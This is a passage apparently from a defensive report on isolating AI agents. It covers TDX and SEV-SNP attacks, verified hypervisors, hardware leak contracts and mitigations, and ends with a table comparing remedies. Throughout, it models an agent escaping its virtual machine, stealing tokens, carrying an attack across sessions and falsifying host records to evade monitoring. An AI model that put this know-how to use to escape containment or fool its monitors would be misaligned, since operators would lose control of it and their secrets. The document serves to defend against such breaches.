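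There is less evidence about Intel's TDX. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research in which a host traced which parts of memory a TDX guest used, though not the contents. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged TDX attestation reports using a small circuit board that drops some writes to memory. An agent could not install the board without a person's help. Fewer of the attacks described here target TDX than SEV-SNP, but that doesn't show that TDX is stronger.

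All the attacks on AMD's protected guests start with control of the host, so an agent would first have to escape its own virtual machine. Confidential computing is therefore useful extra protection for a laboratory's secrets, but a poor reason to run an agent on the same machine as those secrets.

### What a proof can promise

A mathematical proof about a hypervisor covers every situation within its assumptions, while testing can check only some of them. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small part of Amazon's hypervisor that controls all access to guests' memory, registers and devices, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. Amazon has proved that this part keeps guests' data private and unaltered and is free of certain common programming errors.

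The proof currently covers the operations that start, run and stop a virtual machine. A proof of this kind would rule out a mistake like the one in KVM if it covered the faulty operation. But like seL4's proof, it assumes the hardware is correct, so it would not have ruled out any of the processor flaws.

seL4's proofs have a further limit that matters for AI servers. They assume that any device able to write to memory directly is either absent or well behaved. Graphics cards write to memory directly, and GPUBreach took over its host by corrupting memory that the card was allowed to change. Proofs also take a great deal of expert work, which is one reason people have applied them mainly to small programs.

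#### Hardware contracts

To prove anything about leaks, developers need a hardware contract, the kind of statement that Revizor tests chips against. For a program p that starts in visible state a, let L(p, a) be everything the contract allows the chip to reveal. Let O(p, a, m) be what an attacker can actually measure if the chip's hidden state is m. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program p, every pair of visible states a and a′, and every hidden state m,

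L(p, a) = L(p, a′) implies O(p, a, m) = O(p, a′, m).

In other words, if two secrets look the same under the contract, no measurement can distinguish them.

Reineke gives the example of a toy processor that divides by 0 or 1 faster than by any other number. If the contract lets the chip reveal whether a divisor is 0 or 1, dividing by 1 may be faster, but dividing by 5 and by 9 must take equally long. The chip satisfies this contract. It would violate a stricter one that allowed nothing about the divisor to leak, because all divisions would then have to take the same time.

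With the first contract, a programmer knows not to divide by a secret number. Today programmers mostly have to learn such rules from published attacks. If a tool like Revizor finds no violations on a finished chip, there may still be some. To prove there are none, researchers need the chip's confidential design.

Even a proven contract does not stop a deliberate sender. Stopping one takes something more like time protection. Contracts also do not cover Rowhammer, because they describe what a chip reveals, not whether its memory keeps the right contents.

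### Planning for the boundary to fail

Some measures reduce the harm from a breach without preventing it.

**Short sessions** stop slow attacks. A one-hour limit would almost always have stopped L1TF Reloaded and would have cut off GPUThor's four-day search, but it would not have stopped VMScape or the fastest run of Phoenix.

An agent could also continue an attack in its next session if it saved what it learned. Long tasks require saved files, so the operator can't delete everything between sessions.

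**Fresh machines** make saved information less useful. Replacing only the virtual machine helps less, because the host's kernel stays in the same place in memory until the host restarts. If the agent's next session runs on the same host, its earlier work may still apply. Restarting the host too takes longer and interrupts every other agent on it. Fresh virtual machines also help with processor fixes, which can require a full stop and start, as they did for Google's customers in The Hacker News' report on Zen 5.

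**Narrow credentials** are passwords or keys that work only briefly and for one purpose. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reports an August 2026 test in which researchers stole an access token from a neighboring program on Cloudflare's servers at up to 12 bits per second. A 300-byte token would take 200 seconds to steal at that rate, so replacing it every hour would limit how long the thief could use it but would not prevent the theft. AWS already offers temporary credentials that change frequently.

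An attacker who can still read the host can also steal a token's replacement, so what a token can be used for matters more than how long it lasts. A token that can only download public software is hardly worth stealing.

**Monitoring on other hardware** keeps working even if the agent takes over its host, provided it relies on evidence the agent can't alter. The agent could then falsify the host's own records. But the model usually runs on a different machine, which sends its commands to the sandbox, and the operator can record the commands on that machine. The operator can also watch network traffic at the switch.

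Amazon moved many management tasks from the main processor to separate cards. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, these cards usually sit in the same enclosure as the server and share its power supply. They are much better separated than a program on the host, but not as well separated as a different machine. Monitoring can miss an attack, as it did with L1TF Reloaded, so it cannot replace the other measures.

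### The remedies compared

The table shows which breaches by an agent each remedy can stop. A private machine with no secrets on it combines the remedies in the first two rows and stops the most breaches, but an agent could still take over that machine.

| Remedy | Reading | Changing | Signalling | Earlier case it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine per agent | Other agents' data | Other agents' data | Between agents on one machine | L1TF Reloaded's theft from another guest |
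| No secrets on the host | Leaves little to steal | No | No | VMScape's theft of a disk key |
| Secret-free hypervisor | Most leaks through the hypervisor | No | No | L1TF Reloaded |
| Hyperthreading off | Between threads on a core | No | Between threads on a core | The Loongson leak |
| Small hypervisor | Some software bugs | Some software bugs | No | Possibly the August 2026 escape |
| No speculation | Speculative leaks | No | No | Meltdown and Spectre |
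| No network | No, but limits use of stolen data | No | Over the network only | None |
| Confidential computing for the secrets | Partly, after a host takeover | Partly, after a host takeover | No | Reading other guests through the KVM bug |
| Verified hypervisor | Bugs the proof covers | Bugs the proof covers | No | The KVM bug, if covered |
| Short sessions on fresh machines | Slow attacks | Slow attacks | No | L1TF Reloaded and GPUThor |
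| Narrow credentials | No, but limits use of stolen keys | No | No | None |
| Monitoring on other hardware | Only if someone reacts in time | Only if someone reacts in time | Only if someone reacts in time | None for certain |
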